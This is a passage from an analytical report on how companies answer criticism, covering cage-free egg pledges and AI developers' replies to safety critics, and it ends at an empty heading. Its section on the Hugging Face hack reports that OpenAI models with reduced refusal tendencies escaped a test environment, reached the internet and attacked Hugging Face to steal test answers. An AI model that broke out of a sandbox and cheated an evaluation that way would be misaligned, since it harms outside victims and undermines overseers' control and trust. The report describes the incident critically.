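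A more basic problem is that the model can assess only a reply's wording, not whether it is true. "We will remove every lock by 1 March" counts as specific even if nobody removes a lock. If investors begin to rely on such an index, companies will learn to include numbers in their replies.

Measures that combine words with results can also mislead. Chortareas and colleagues examined an index that divides the growth in a company's emissions by how much its executives talked about climate the year before. Suppose two companies' emissions both grow by 10 percent. The one that mentioned climate five times per thousand phrases scores 2, and the one that mentioned it once scores 10. The quieter company looks worse, though most people would find the other more hypocritical. The researchers don't treat the index as a measure of dishonesty, and they suggest a simpler test that flags companies for further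 investigation when a lot of climate talk is followed by rising emissions. Even a flagged company may have been discussing floods that threaten its warehouses, without promising anything.

They also tested whether the index was related to how much companies borrow from banks. They found a relationship when they compared different companies in the same industry, but when they compared each company with itself in other years, about four-fifths of it disappeared and the rest was not statistically significant. Companies differ in lasting ways, such as their style of reporting, and these differences can easily be mistaken for the effect of a reply. To judge a reply to an attack, it is safer to compare the company's own statements before and after.

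### Separating policies from outcomes in ratings

Since many ratings reward plans as well as results, researchers can learn more by splitting the score into its parts, as Bams and colleagues did when they compared announced policies with accidents and pollution. The same can be done with scorecards of AI developers. It helps to use three groups:

- **Policies:** the clothing company has a rule against locked exits.
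- **Practices:** inspectors visit each factory twice a year, at night.
- **Outcomes:** inspectors find fewer locked doors, and fewer workers get hurt.

Comparing policies with practices can reveal a policy–practice gap, and comparing practices with outcomes a means–ends gap.

Two rating agencies can score the same facts differently. Suppose one gives a point each for a safety policy, a board committee, staff training and a falling accident rate, while another uses the same list but gives three points for the accident rate. A company with the first three and a rising accident rate scores 75 percent with the first agency and 50 percent with the second. Agencies also choose different items. Marquis and Toffel remark that most pick indicators that reflect their own cultural norms, ideological preferences and competitive position. Researchers who find an improvement in one agency's ratings should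 therefore check whether it also appears in another's, and preferably in the underlying facts.

Outcomes are better evidence than policies, but companies usually report their own outcomes. A company that sets up a hotline for injured workers may record twice as many injuries the next year because workers have started to report them, which makes it look less safe than a rival with no hotline.

Outcomes can also be too rare to show quickly whether a reply was substantive. Suppose 60 factories supply the clothing company, all with locked doors, and each has a 1 percent chance of a fire in any year. Counting locked doors would reveal the problem on the first night, but the chance of a year without a fire is 0.99^60, or about 55 percent. The company could do nothing and still, more often than not, report no fires that year.

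### Tracking promises to their deadlines: cage-free eggs

Some promises can be checked once their deadline passes. Since the 2000s, animal welfare groups have pressed food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Companies have made more than 2,000 pledges in response, most of them since 2015 and many with a public deadline. According to Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice*, a review for animal advocates, a pledge counts as fulfilled once the company announces that all its eggs are cage-free. Campaigners check the announcement against company reports, suppliers' statements or outside audits.

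By August 2025, companies had fulfilled 92 percent of the cage-free egg pledges due by the end of 2024, according to a coalition of campaign groups whose report covered 1,147 companies (Food Processing, *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled*). But more than 1,000 other pledges were due in 2025, and by February 2026 companies had fulfilled only 64 percent of all pledges due by the end of 2025.

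Faunalytics doesn't give a separate rate for the pledges due in 2025, but the other figures allow a rough estimate.

| Deadline | Pledges | Fulfilled by February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 or earlier | about 1,150 | 93% |
| 2025 | about 1,000 | about 31% (estimated) |
| All up to 2025 | about 2,150 | 64% |

Companies had met 93% of the earlier pledges but only an estimated 31% of those that had just fallen due. The second figure is (0.64 × 2,150 − 0.93 × 1,150) / 1,000 ≈ 0.31. Some of the unmet pledges in the second group will be late rather than broken, since the deadline had passed only weeks before. A count that stopped in 2024 would have greatly overstated how often companies keep their pledges in general.

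Researchers can also dismiss a promise too early. Leading American restaurants and convenience stores that kept their pledges took 6.57 years on average to do so. A researcher who checked two years after the announcement would have classified most of these pledges as symbolic.

The share of pledges that companies fulfil can differ greatly from the share of eggs affected. If nine cafés that use a million eggs each keep their word and a supermarket that uses 91 million doesn't, the fulfilment rate is 90 percent, but only 9 percent of the eggs are affected. Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare* reports that Kroger, one of the largest American grocers, is among the companies that missed the 2025 deadline.

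A company may also change its promise before the deadline. The coalition praised Unilever in 2025. A year later, in the press release *Asia Left Behind* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026), campaigners complained that the company planned to drop its goal of 100 percent cage-free eggs worldwide. Kraft Heinz's new policy covers only North America and Europe, and Sodexo has extended its deadline to as late as 2035 in some countries. According to The Humane League's campaign page *TELL CORPORATE EXECS*, other companies have removed their deadlines from their websites. Ohlemeier (2026), citing the same group, reports in *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* that the baker Flowers Foods and the dairy company Land O'Lakes removed their policies altogether. Trackers need dated copies of the original promise, or they may check a company against an easier one.

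A worldwide average can hide large regional differences. The hotel group IHG reported that 99.2 percent of its American hotels met its egg commitment in 2025, compared with none in Greater China. Unilever reported 100 percent cage-free eggs in Europe and North America, but 7 percent in Asia and Oceania in 2023. Mukha (2026) found in *Company Perspectives On Cage-Free Egg Commitments In China* that most companies missed their 2025 pledges in China.

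Even a "fulfilled" pledge can mean different things. In 2026 campaigners congratulated Lagardère Travel Retail, which runs shops in airports and stations, on reaching 100 percent cage-free eggs worldwide. In Asia, physical eggs made up 62 percent of the company's figure, EIN Presswire (2026) reported, and the company also used credits, which let a company pay for cage-free production without using those eggs itself. Buying credits may free as many hens as buying the eggs would, but only if the money leads a farmer to keep more hens outside cages.

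A company can buy real cage-free eggs without increasing the number of cage-free hens. Suppose a tenth of a country's hens are already cage-free. The company can keep its pledge by buying their eggs, while the previous buyers switch to eggs from caged hens. Figures for the whole flock are a useful check because they don't depend on what egg buyers report. About 46 percent of American hens are now cage-free, up from 6 percent in 2015. One researcher had estimated that the share would need to reach 75 percent by 2025 for companies to keep all their pledges.

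The pledges do seem to have moved some hens out of cages. Faunalytics cites a study of 44 countries over 13 years, in which each new pledge was associated with an increase of 0.035 percentage points in the share of hens outside cages, or 3.5 points per hundred pledges. The study accounted for laws, the most obvious rival explanation. The European Union banned the barest cages from 2012, and ten American states have restricted cages or the sale of eggs from caged hens. Public opinion is harder to account for, and it might lead both companies to make pledges and farmers to change their barns.

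Whether companies would have made the pledges without a campaign is a separate question. The charity evaluator Founders Pledge found in 2018 that many large companies had announced pledges right after a campaign against them, some in joint press releases with the campaigners. When there were no campaigns, companies made no further pledges. The timing alone doesn't prove that the campaigns caused the pledges, but it is unlikely to be a coincidence.

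A missed deadline does not prove that a company was insincere. Campaigners often pushed for a date, or companies copied one another's, without working out how long the change would take. Companies also blame a shortage of cage-free eggs. That excuse looks weak in the United States, where none of 37 egg producers surveyed expected a lasting shortage in 2025 or 2026. It may be more reasonable in parts of Asia, where producers report problems with land, costs and disease.

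Campaigners have had much less success with a broader promise about chickens raised for meat, which requires more space, better housing, different breeds, less painful slaughter and outside audits. Companies had fulfilled only 6 percent of the promises due by the end of 2025, and 76 percent of the companies had not reported any progress. Slower-growing breeds are expensive, so the low rate may be due more to cost than to dishonesty.

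### Scoring an invented reply

Suppose the clothing company answers the activists like this:

> "Nobody who makes our clothes should work behind a locked door. By 31 March, all 60 factories that sew for us will have exits that open from the inside. We have set aside $3 million for the work. An independent firm will inspect every factory, and we will summarise its findings in our annual report. We are also doubling our scholarship fund."

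Suppose also that 45 of the factories are in a country whose government had already ordered such exits by 30 June. Each question is worth up to two points.

| Question | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does it address the accusation? | 2 | It deals with the doors, though it doesn't admit that any were locked |
| Does it name a dated and measurable act? | 2 | 60 factories by 31 March |
| Does it cost something? | 1 | $50,000 a factory is real money, but the company has not spent it yet |
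| Does it bind the company? | 0 | Nothing happens if it misses the date |
| Does it allow outside checking? | 1 | The company chooses the inspectors and publishes only a summary |
| Would it have happened anyway? | 1 | The law would have changed 45 factories three months later |
| **Total** | **7 of 12** | |

The company gets no points for the scholarships, because they have nothing to do with the locked doors. It could gain three points by promising to compensate workers for every night after 31 March that the doors are locked, and by letting their union choose the inspectors and publish the full results.

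The total is not a probability and shouldn't decide the matter by itself. Suppose a rival with one factory answers the same accusation by saying, "We took the locks off last night, and any reporter can come and try the doors." The reply would get full marks for addressing the accusation, naming a measurable act, allowing outside checks and doing something no law required, but nothing for cost or for binding the company. Its 8 points would be only one more than the clothing company's score, even though the rival's workers are already safer if the doors do open.

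## What have AI developers said when their safety was criticised?

AI developers have had to answer their own researchers as well as outside activists, regulators, lawmakers and a bereaved family. A researcher can resign and a regulator can ban a product, but a protester can do little unless journalists or officials take notice. The research on boycotts covers only outside activists, so it may not apply to the other critics.

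The table lists some of the best-known episodes. The days run from the criticism to the company's first public reply.

| Date | Critic | Charge or demand | Reply | Days | Kind of reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 March 2023 | Future of Life Institute (activists) | Pause the training of systems beyond GPT-4 | OpenAI spent "more than 6 months" making GPT-4 safer | 7 | Answers the charge, loosely |
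| 31 March 2023 | Italy's data protection authority (regulator) | Unlawful use of personal data, no age checks | The same post | 5 | Answers the charge |
| 17 May 2024 | Jan Leike (departing employee) | OpenAI puts products before safety | "he's right we have a lot more to do" | 0 | Concedes in words |
| 17 May 2024 | Former OpenAI employees, through the news site Vox | Exit agreements threaten their shares | "this is on me" | 1 | Concedes |
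| 26 August 2025 | The Raine family (litigants) | ChatGPT contributed to their son's death | OpenAI's safeguards can weaken in long conversations | 0 | Answers, with a partial admission |
| 29 August 2025 | 60 UK lawmakers, with the campaign group PauseAI | Google broke a promise to publish safety details | Google is keeping its commitments | 0 | Answers the charge |
| From 31 August 2025 | Hunger strikers (activists) | Stop the race to build more powerful AI | Nothing from Anthropic, a general assurance from Google DeepMind | – | Silence; good works |
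| 16 July 2026 | Hugging Face (victim) | An unknown AI agent broke into its systems | OpenAI's models did it | 5 | Answers, with an admission |
| 28 July 2026 | More than 1,100 AI company employees | The US government should prepare ways to slow AI | OpenAI and Anthropic endorse the letter | 1 | Not an attack |
| 9 September 2026 | A researcher who resigned from Anthropic, among others | AI is heading somewhere dangerous | Altman promises to let outside evaluators into OpenAI | 3 | Concedes in words |
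| 8 October 2026 | Three researchers fired by OpenAI | OpenAI fired them for putting safety first | The firings were not about safety concerns | 1 | Answers the charge |

No row shows a company simply attacking its accuser. OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits in 2025 come closest.

### Answering the charge without naming the critic

OpenAI published *Our approach to AI safety* on 5 April 2023. The post answers the Italian regulator fairly closely, though it names neither the regulator nor the activists. The regulator had objected to OpenAI's collection of personal data, ChatGPT's false statements about people and the lack of age checks, and the post has sections on privacy, factual accuracy and protecting children.

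The activists' open letter had asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI's six months of safety work on GPT-4 did not address this demand, which was about later systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to the letter directly on 13 April, telling an audience at MIT that it was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time.

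In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. The same day, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most*, a post about users in distress that mentioned "recent heartbreaking cases" but did not name him. OpenAI admitted in the post that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, which was close to part of what the family alleged. Its lawyers later argued in court that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm, which does not contradict the earlier admission.

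Google was criticised over the safety document, or model card, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it had joined other developers in promising to be open about how they test their models. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the model card about three weeks later. PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London office on 30 June, and on 29 August it released an open letter in which 60 UK lawmakers accused Google of breaking its pledge. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers had examined the model. In the spring it had also said that the March version was experimental, so no model card was due yet. The strength of this justification depends on whether a model that the public can use counts as released.

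### Conceding in words

Two leaders of OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in the same week of May 2024. Sutskever didn't criticise the company and, according to Fortune (2024), suggested that he was leaving to pursue a personal project. Leike wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a back seat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). Altman agreed within hours that there was a lot more to do and said that OpenAI was committed to doing it, but he didn't specify what needed to be done.

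His answer about the exit agreements was much more specific. Vox had reported that departing employees could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI. Altman wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's shares and never would, that the clause should not have existed, and that he hadn't known about it but should have. In Benoit's terms, he combined an apology, an excuse and a promise of corrective action. The two replies probably differ partly because a company can't delete its culture the way it can delete a clause.

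OpenAI's critics also had different concerns. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) noted that some thought the company was deluded about how powerful its systems would become, while others thought the real dangers were discrimination, scams and lost jobs. Reassurances about superhuman AI would not have satisfied either group.

By 28 May OpenAI had also announced a Safety and Security Committee. Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, pointed out that Altman would lead it only weeks after dismantling the previous safety team. Critics later used the committee, as activists can use the committees that companies set up after boycotts, when three researchers whom OpenAI had fired addressed a letter to it in October 2026.

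### Silence and general assurances

At the end of August 2025 Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. A few days later Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet started another outside Google DeepMind in London. Anthropic doesn't seem to have replied in public. Google DeepMind gave journalists a statement about AI's potential to improve people's lives and the priority the company gave to safety. Of the replies in the table, this is the most similar to a boycotted company's press release about literacy.

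The London hunger strikers asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, only to say that his company would stop developing more powerful models if the other AI companies did too. By July 2026, Google researcher Stephanie Chan was listing Hassabis among the AI leaders who had publicly supported having the ability to slow down. Nobody has shown that the hunger strike contributed to his support.

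Companies sometimes ignore criticism from employees too. OpenAI did not respond when Fortune (2024) asked it in August about the departure of many of its safety researchers. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, told the magazine that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish about the risks. If he was right, OpenAI's safety posts are less reliable evidence of what its researchers think.

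### The Hugging Face hack

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI said that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and code. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack five days earlier without knowing whose AI was responsible. OpenAI had been testing how well several models could exploit security flaws, and had reduced their usual tendency to refuse such work. The models escaped the closed test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*).

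"We had a significant security incident during evaluation of our models," Altman wrote, as quoted by Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. The company's longer post, OpenAI (2026), uses most of Benoit's strategies:

| What OpenAI wrote | What it does |
|---|---|
| The incident was "driven by a combination of OpenAI models" | Admits the act |
| The models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test | Excuses it, by ruling out a worse motive |
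| Such incidents will probably "become more commonplace" | Makes it seem less exceptional |
| New controls would come "at the cost of research velocity" | Promises corrective action with a price |
| Such models can help defenders repair flaws "at machine speed" | Bolsters OpenAI's image |

The post thanks Hugging Face but does not apologise to it. It promises oversight by the Safety and Security Committee and ends by encouraging security teams to apply for access to OpenAI's models. Later updates add that outside security and AI safety experts were helping. This is the mixture of acknowledgement and institutional content that Elsbach found most persuasive in the cattle industry.

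Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). He also said that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". This view suits Hugging Face, whose business is built on sharing models openly.

Fortune (2026) described heavy pressure on OpenAI from security researchers and executives to disclose more after the admission. The company promised a report, which appeared four weeks later, on 26 August. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) says that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. That makes the excuse in the July post look weaker. Ignored warnings also move the hack closer to what Coombs calls a preventable crisis, for which an excuse is not enough.

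OpenAI called the hack a "warning shot" to the world, according to Muncaster's *OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI was presenting the incident as a lesson for everyone, which it may well have been, but its own staff needed that lesson first.

### A staff letter that the employer helped to write

A week after OpenAI's admission, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories do not accuse their employers of anything. They ask the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research, since no company or country wants to slow down alone. The blogger Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

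Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed the letter, and by the next day both companies had endorsed it. OpenAI wrote that AI might one day advance so fast that "the world will need to pace the rate" of progress. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Since OpenAI helped to write the letter, by Altman's account, its endorsement is neither a concession nor a reply to an attack.

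The 2023 letter came from outsiders who wanted the labs to stop at once, and OpenAI's post did not mention it. OpenAI endorsed the later letter, in which insiders asked the government to prepare for a slowdown that might never happen. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI, complained that the later letter was "softpedaling" the danger. The endorsement required no immediate sacrifice from OpenAI, but activists can quote it later, much as the tuna campaigners used the views of Heinz's chief executive.

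### The promise of outside evaluators

By September criticism was coming from several sources. OpenAI was still finding out what its agents had done over the summer. Fortune (2026) reported on 9 September that a researcher had resigned from Anthropic with a warning about AI companies. Two days later The News International's *Sam Altman says OpenAI open to slower AI development amid safety scrutiny* (2026) reported that Altman had told his staff OpenAI was open to slowing AI development. On 12 September he promised to give independent evaluators ongoing access to the company, similar to an employee's.

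It is unclear which critic Altman was answering with his September pledge, or whether he was mainly answering a competitor. Anthropic had already made such a pledge, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, treats Altman's as a response to it. When OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November, it attributed them to a White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

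Within a week, outside experts responded to the offers with a letter, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, that set conditions for both companies to meet, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). Many safety researchers later told NPR that the November programme fell far short of the promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

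### Three dismissals in October 2026

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

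A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and explained themselves separately on X. Much of the dispute concerns METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI. OpenAI had asked METR to examine the hack.

| | Reason that they say OpenAI gave | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and the company was still working out its rules for the investigation |
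| Balesni | He talked too much to outside safety organisations, which implied that he had leaked company secrets | He shared none, removed sensitive details and kept his managers informed |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She had permission for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported within minutes that she had opened a sensitive message by accident |

Korbak says nobody gave him details or put anything in writing. All three deny leaking a story about a new OpenAI model to the press. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". They feared the company would use the dismissals as a reason to cut off METR.

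OpenAI replied within hours of the letter being published. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI denies firing researchers over AI safety warnings* (2026), it wrote that the decisions to fire the three researchers "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". It said that an investigation had found a breach of trust going beyond what the three had disclosed. It also praised their willingness to challenge ideas, agreed with their recommendations and said that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) noted that the company gave no more specific reason for the firings.

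The two accounts overlap more than their tone suggests. The researchers admit some of the acts, such as opening the email and sharing edited documents, but dispute that these broke the rules at the time or deserved dismissal. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that each of them had broken its policies more than once. In NPR's paraphrase, OpenAI also said the mishandling "went beyond" their work with an outside evaluation group. This suggests that contact with evaluators may have been part of the complaint, though OpenAI did not link the firings to METR when it spoke to Fortune.

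Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI has the findings of its investigation but may have legal reasons for not publishing what it thinks its former staff did. The three have given details, but they have an interest in the outcome. Even a real breach could be a pretext if other employees did the same and kept their jobs. The best evidence would be a comparison with how OpenAI treated similar cases, which only OpenAI can make.

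In 2024 OpenAI had already fired two other safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said he had shared a safety document with outside researchers after removing anything sensitive, which is close to Balesni's defence. But five dismissals don't establish that OpenAI punishes dissent, because safety researchers talk to outsiders more than most employees do and would be fired more often even under a fairly enforced secrecy rule. Support for slowing AI can't explain the firings by itself either. Wang had coined the term "pacing", but 394 OpenAI employees, including the chief research officer and the head of safety, signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

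The researchers' warning about fear among their former colleagues is sound whichever account is true. Employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it, so their safest course is to say less to outsiders. OpenAI could publish clear rules on how staff may work with outside organisations, as requested in the letter. That would reduce the fear without requiring the company to discuss anyone's personal conduct.

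### How well does the research on boycotts fit?

AI developers seem more willing than boycotted companies to discuss the subject of a complaint, even when they don't name who made it. One likely reason is that they have less choice. A clothing company criticised over locked doors can talk about its scholarships, which are unrelated. An AI developer's most obvious good work is its safety research, which is also what its critics call inadequate, so a post about that research is both a prosocial claim and an answer to the criticism.

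Part of the contrast, however, comes from how the statements were selected. McDonnell and King counted every prosocial release, whatever its subject. The table above starts with well-known replies to criticism, so naturally most of its posts address the criticism. A developer may also have published dozens of posts about medicine, education or charity in the same months. On 8 October 2026, the day the fired researchers published their letter, OpenAI posted a report on how it had disrupted deceptive operations that used AI. A strict count using the boycott study's method would include that report as a prosocial claim.

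The fastest and most specific replies went to people inside the company or in court. Altman answered Leike within hours and the former employees within a day, while the hunger strikers received either no reply or a general assurance. This makes sense if a developer depends more on a few hundred researchers, who can easily find work at a competitor, than on any group of customers. That dependence would also explain why OpenAI kept praising people it had just fired. But the evidence is only a handful of cases, and journalists are more likely to record a quarrel between a famous company and its staff than a protest that everyone ignored.

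The hunger strikers' choice of targets fits King and McDonnell's finding about companies with a responsible image, since Anthropic and Google DeepMind both talk a lot about the dangers of AI.

### What the timing of a reply can show

Developers also time safety posts to other events, so a post that appears a few days after an accusation may not be a reply to it. On 17 May 2024, the day of Leike's accusation, Google DeepMind released its first safety framework, a set of published rules for how a developer tests its models for severe dangers and what it will do if it finds them. Google must have started writing it before the accusation, and the Seoul summit was four days away. OpenAI published a list of its safety practices on the summit's opening day, so the summit may have prompted that post as much as Leike did. Several companies issued or revised frameworks shortly before the next summit,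 in Paris in February 2025, because they had promised in Seoul to publish them by then.

OpenAI also publishes so often now that a new item is likely to appear soon after a criticism by coincidence. Its *Safety* page lists nine items from 7 October to 9 November 2026. Of the 27 days from 7 October to 2 November, 21 were followed by a new item within a week, so anyone who criticised the company on a random day in that period would have had a 78 percent chance of an apparent reply. The chance is still 63 percent (17 of 27 days) if only the six items that OpenAI labels "Safety" are counted, and not those it labels as products, publications or security.

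The number of days can also mislead in the other direction. Journalists usually ask for comment before they publish, so a company may have had days to prepare a same-day reply that looks like panic. OpenAI told NPR that an internal memo agreeing with the fired researchers' recommendations had gone to staff on 7 October, the day before the letter became public, which is minus one day by the table's count.

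A company's explanation of why it published a post is better evidence than the post's date. In the post on users in distress, OpenAI wrote that it had planned to say more after its next major update, but that the recent cases had made it important to do so now. This comes close to admitting that the cases brought the post forward. A match between a post's content and a specific criticism is also evidence. The post of April 2023 covered three of the Italian regulator's complaints within five days, which would be a surprising coincidence if it were not a reply.

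Nobody seems to have counted AI developers' safety posts before and after criticism, as McDonnell and King did with press releases. This would be harder because only a handful of companies develop the most advanced AI, and criticism of one also affects the others. Fortune reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training after the summer's incidents, so Anthropic's behaviour can't show what OpenAI would have done if nobody had criticised it.

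A researcher could instead compare how often one company posts about different topics. If OpenAI published more posts about controlling AI agents after July 2026, but not more about protecting teenagers, the hack would be a more likely cause than a general increase in publishing.

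## What did AI developers change after the criticism?

To learn what a developer changed, one has to check whether it kept its promises, which is possible only if the promises were specific and somebody can see the results. Counting its safety posts would show only how much it talks about safety.

### The commitments to the White House

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, gave the White House eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to:

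- have people attack their models in search of dangers
- share information about risks
- guard their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model)
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- mark AI-generated audio and images
- report publicly on what their models can do
- research risks to society
- apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues. A company earned a point only if it had published enough evidence itself by the end of 2024.

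The average score was 53.3 percent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 percent (25 of the 30 points), followed by Anthropic with 80 percent, and Apple came last with 13.3 percent. (The text gives Adobe 36.7 percent, but the study's averages fit a score of 50 percent.)

Companies scored highest for marking AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92.2 percent. But half of them, eight companies, made no models that generate audio or images and still received the full four points each, as many as Apple earned in total.

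The lowest average score, 17 percent, was for securing model weights, where eleven companies scored zero. (The text also gives this average as 22.9 percent, which does not match the individual companies' scores.) Some of the eleven may have had poor security, while others may have withheld details that could help attackers. The companies had promised public reports under only one of the eight commitments, so a company could keep a promise and still get no points for it.

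The scoring could also be generous, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for a helpful step even when a company's other conduct contradicted it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The study has no scores from before the commitments, so it can't show that the commitments changed anything. Every company reported its models' capabilities, for example, but companies may have done so anyway because it advertises the models. The first seven signatories scored 69 percent on average, and the group that signed in September scored 44.6 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories scored higher because their business practices already suited the commitments better.

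### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

Only Google and Inflection earned the point for giving their trust and safety teams enough resources or authority. OpenAI did not, and its best-known broken promise was also about resources for a safety team.

In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, when the team's leaders, Sutskever and Leike, left. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people, that the team had never received close to 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests.

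OpenAI doesn't seem to have published any figures showing that it kept the promise, and the team it made the promise to no longer existed. OpenAI could say that the four years were not over and that other teams were doing safety research too.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing by July 2023 and used 1,000 units in 2026 alone. A fifth of the 100 units, spread evenly over four years, would be 5 units a year, or half a percent of what the company used in 2026. A fast-growing company could therefore keep such a promise while devoting a tiny share of its computing to safety.

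### Safety frameworks, promised and rewritten

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more signed later. The companies agreed to define in their frameworks what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

Twelve of the 20 signatories had published a framework or a draft of one by March 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind deserve little credit for meeting the deadline, because they already had frameworks when they signed. The promise probably had more effect on Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, which all published their first frameworks in the days before the Paris summit. Elon Musk's xAI published a draft in time and said it would finish the final version within three months, but took about six.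 Mistral, in France, and Zhipu, in China, were among the signatories that still had no framework in March.

A company can rewrite its framework without breaking its promise to publish one. The leading developers have since weakened their frameworks in some places and strengthened them in others.

| Revision | Weaker | Stronger |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Stopped tracking persuasion as a severe danger; may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without similar ones | Began studying further dangers, such as models that hide what they can do |
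| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | | Added a threshold for harmful manipulation, and paid more attention to models that might resist control |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Dropped its promise to stop training more capable models if its safeguards were not ready | Promised regular risk reports, some of them with outside review |

OpenAI said its rules for users and products were a better way to deal with persuasion. Five months later, Google DeepMind added manipulation, a closely related danger, to its framework, so the two companies' experts evidently disagreed about which policies should cover such dangers.

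OpenAI and Anthropic both explained their larger retreats by pointing to their competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. This is a serious argument, but a company that merely wanted to keep up would also make it. If a company's promise lapses when a rival behaves badly, the public has the least protection when the danger is greatest.

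Anthropic's new reports have at least given outsiders something to dispute. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examines what Anthropic wrote in August about the danger of AI speeding up AI research. METR, the nonprofit that also looked into the Hugging Face hack, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But it thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

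### Safety documents for new models

Google defended its late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro by calling the March version experimental. OpenAI used a similar argument in April 2025, when it released GPT-4.1 without a safety document and said that the model was not at the frontier. In July, xAI released Grok 4 and published its model card about six weeks later. In all three cases, the company decided for itself which models needed a safety document or when to publish one.

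Google did better with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, when it published both a model card and a separate report on severe dangers. OpenAI now issues documents even for smaller updates, including an addendum on GPT-6.1 Terra dated 26 October 2026. This is a change from GPT-4.1, though a document published on time can still omit the most worrying test.

### Letting former employees speak

OpenAI quickly kept its promise about exit agreements. Within about a week of Vox's report in May 2024, it wrote to former employees, releasing them from their agreements not to criticise the company and telling them it would not cancel their shares. It also removed the ban on criticism from its standard exit documents. The release did not cover agreements in which both sides had promised not to criticise each other.

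The best evidence that the release worked is that former employees used it. By August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo was criticising OpenAI by name in Fortune. The change required little of OpenAI. It was also easy for others to check, because hundreds of people held the letter and any of them could have shown it to a reporter if the company went back on it.

The release didn't allow anyone to disclose confidential information, which matters for safety researchers because their most useful criticisms may depend on what they saw at work. The three researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026 were free to criticise the company afterwards, but two of them say it fired them over contacts they had with outside safety organisations while employed there.

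### Two scorecards that disagree

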